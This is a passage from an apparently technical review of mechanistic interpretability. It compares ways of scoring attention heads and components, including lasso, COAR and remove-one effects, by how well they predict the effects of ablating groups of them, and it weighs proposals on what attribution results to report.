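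### Which scores predict the removal of a group?

Summing single-component effects can predict joint ablations poorly. When Shah and colleagues ablated 5% of the components of an image classifier, the correlation with the actual outputs was 0.65 for COAR's predictions and 0.34 for the summed remove-one effects. COAR's accuracy declined slowly outside the range it was fitted on. In another classifier, its correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 as the ablated share rose from 10% to 15%.

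In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. They set random subsets of heads to zero and fitted a lasso, a regression that pushes most coefficients to zero. They then removed the five heads with the largest estimated effects and compared the loss of accuracy with the losses from removing five heads chosen in two other ways.

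| Task | Measure again after each removal (5,120 runs) | Rank by remove-one effect (1,024 runs) | Lasso (100 or 200 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.4 points | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| Code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 |

On mathematics and code, the lasso did about as well as ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone, with at most a fifth of the runs. Measuring the effects again after each removal worked best on every task, probably because it reveals heads whose importance depends on which heads have already been removed. It beat the lasso by 25 points on rhyming, far more than the several points by which the lasso's results varied between random samples. Differences of a point or two mean little given that variation.

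The lists of heads were less stable than the damage caused by removing the listed heads. On the mathematics task with 100 runs, the lasso found on average only a third of the five heads with the largest remove-one effects. Two heads accounted for most of the loss, so the rest of the list mattered little. This is a good reason to report a group's joint effect along with its members' scores.

Restore-one effects can also rank heads usefully for removal. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) scored heads in 17 language models by how much restoring each head's clean output improved a corrupted run on a pattern-completion task. They mostly estimated this improvement with a gradient approximation, then set heads to zero in order of score. Removing 12.5% of the heads this way left accuracy an average of 43 points lower than removing the same number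 at random. This supports the ranking as a whole, but the experiment did not test whether the scores predicted the size of the loss.

The effects of removing the same group of components can be nearly additive for one behaviour but not for another. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of models to please users at the expense of accuracy. Removing ten heads together had 0.96 times the summed effect of removing them separately for one type of sycophancy, but 1.27 to 1.48 times for two others. A claim that heads are "nearly additive" should therefore specify the output.

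Whether interactions are worth modelling seems to depend on how many heads the researcher removes. Butler and colleagues pruned heads from three-layer blocks of Llama-3.1-8B, each with 96 heads, and tested the pruned models on history questions. Choosing the heads to keep with ProxySPEX preserved more accuracy than choosing them with a lasso. Bair and colleagues found that removing five heads chosen by their lasso with 300 runs reduced mathematics accuracy by 41.1 points, almost as much as the 41.9 points for ProxySPEX with 500 runs. That comparison is imperfect because ProxySPEX searched only three layers. The two results are still compatible, because heavy pruning moves much further from the clean run than removing five heads does.

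### Four views on what to report

Il Idrissi and colleagues propose three steps. A researcher chooses a quantity worth explaining, such as a prediction or its variance, then a value function that equals this quantity when every feature is present, and then an allocation, which is the rule for dividing the quantity among the features. In patching, the researcher could choose the logit difference, a value function that takes replacements from corrupted prompts, and the Shapley value.

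The recipe reflects their view that the allocation matters less than the value function, but the COAR results are strong evidence against this as a general rule. COAR and the summed remove-one effects used the same classifier, output and ablation method and differed only in how they summarised v, yet one had nearly twice the correlation of the other. The recipe also requires a complete allocation, which rules out remove-one effects even when the question is what happens if a single component fails.

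Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should keep interactions as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate them from the scores. They cite epidemiology, where researchers study interactions between causes for their own sake. In the IOI circuit, the signs of the interactions reflected the heads' roles, but researchers had already established those roles through group ablations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are hard to interpret where a function is spread across many components. In an unfamiliar model, a large interaction is therefore a good reason to run more joint ablations, but not enough to identify a mechanism. In the Qwen experiment, including interaction terms made the report longer without improving its predictions.

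Liu and colleagues defend complete scores by arguing that they put paths, neurons and larger components on a common scale. In a digit classifier, they found a neuron that was active but contributed almost nothing to one output. The scores of the paths through it showed that strong positive and negative contributions cancelled. Without completeness, the path scores might not add up to the neuron's score, which would make the comparison unclear.

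How much an input's paths cancel depends partly on how the method divides interactions. In the toy network, which computes a + b − ab, input a has a direct path scoring 1 and an indirect path scoring −0.5 when both inputs are 1. Another complete method could assign the whole interaction to b, leaving no cancellation between a's paths. A third could assign it all to a, whose paths would then cancel completely. Completeness keeps the levels consistent with each other, but it does not determine how much of a's effect is cancelled.

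Because of the impossibility theorems for input features, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining a concrete task and querying the model directly. For a known group of components, this is hard to improve on, since ablating them together measures the group's effect without any assumption about interactions. But a researcher must first choose which group to test. Llama-3.1-8B has about 9 trillion sets of five heads, too many to ablate one by one, so the researcher needs a score that takes less compute to pick candidates. Bair and colleagues use scores this way, then test the result with a final ablation.

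Direct tests of large groups also need suitable controls. In Pythia-2.8B, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports that removing a group of 443 heads destroyed 97.1% of the model's gain from repeated text. Removing a control group matched by layer destroyed 90.5%, but 222 of its heads were also in the original group, so the similar loss does not show that the original group was unremarkable. Removing a control group of the same size, drawn from heads outside the original group, destroyed only 2.9%.

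Erramilli offers a compromise between scoring and direct testing. The researcher first states the components, the interventions and the intended use, then fits the simplest model that could serve that use, and adds interactions only if the error on held-out interventions is too large. This is the most practical of the proposals, because a failed prediction gives the researcher a reason to change the report. It supports conclusions only about the tested interventions. Erramilli acknowledges that the additive model for Qwen predicts refusal without showing that its eight directions are the mechanism Qwen uses.
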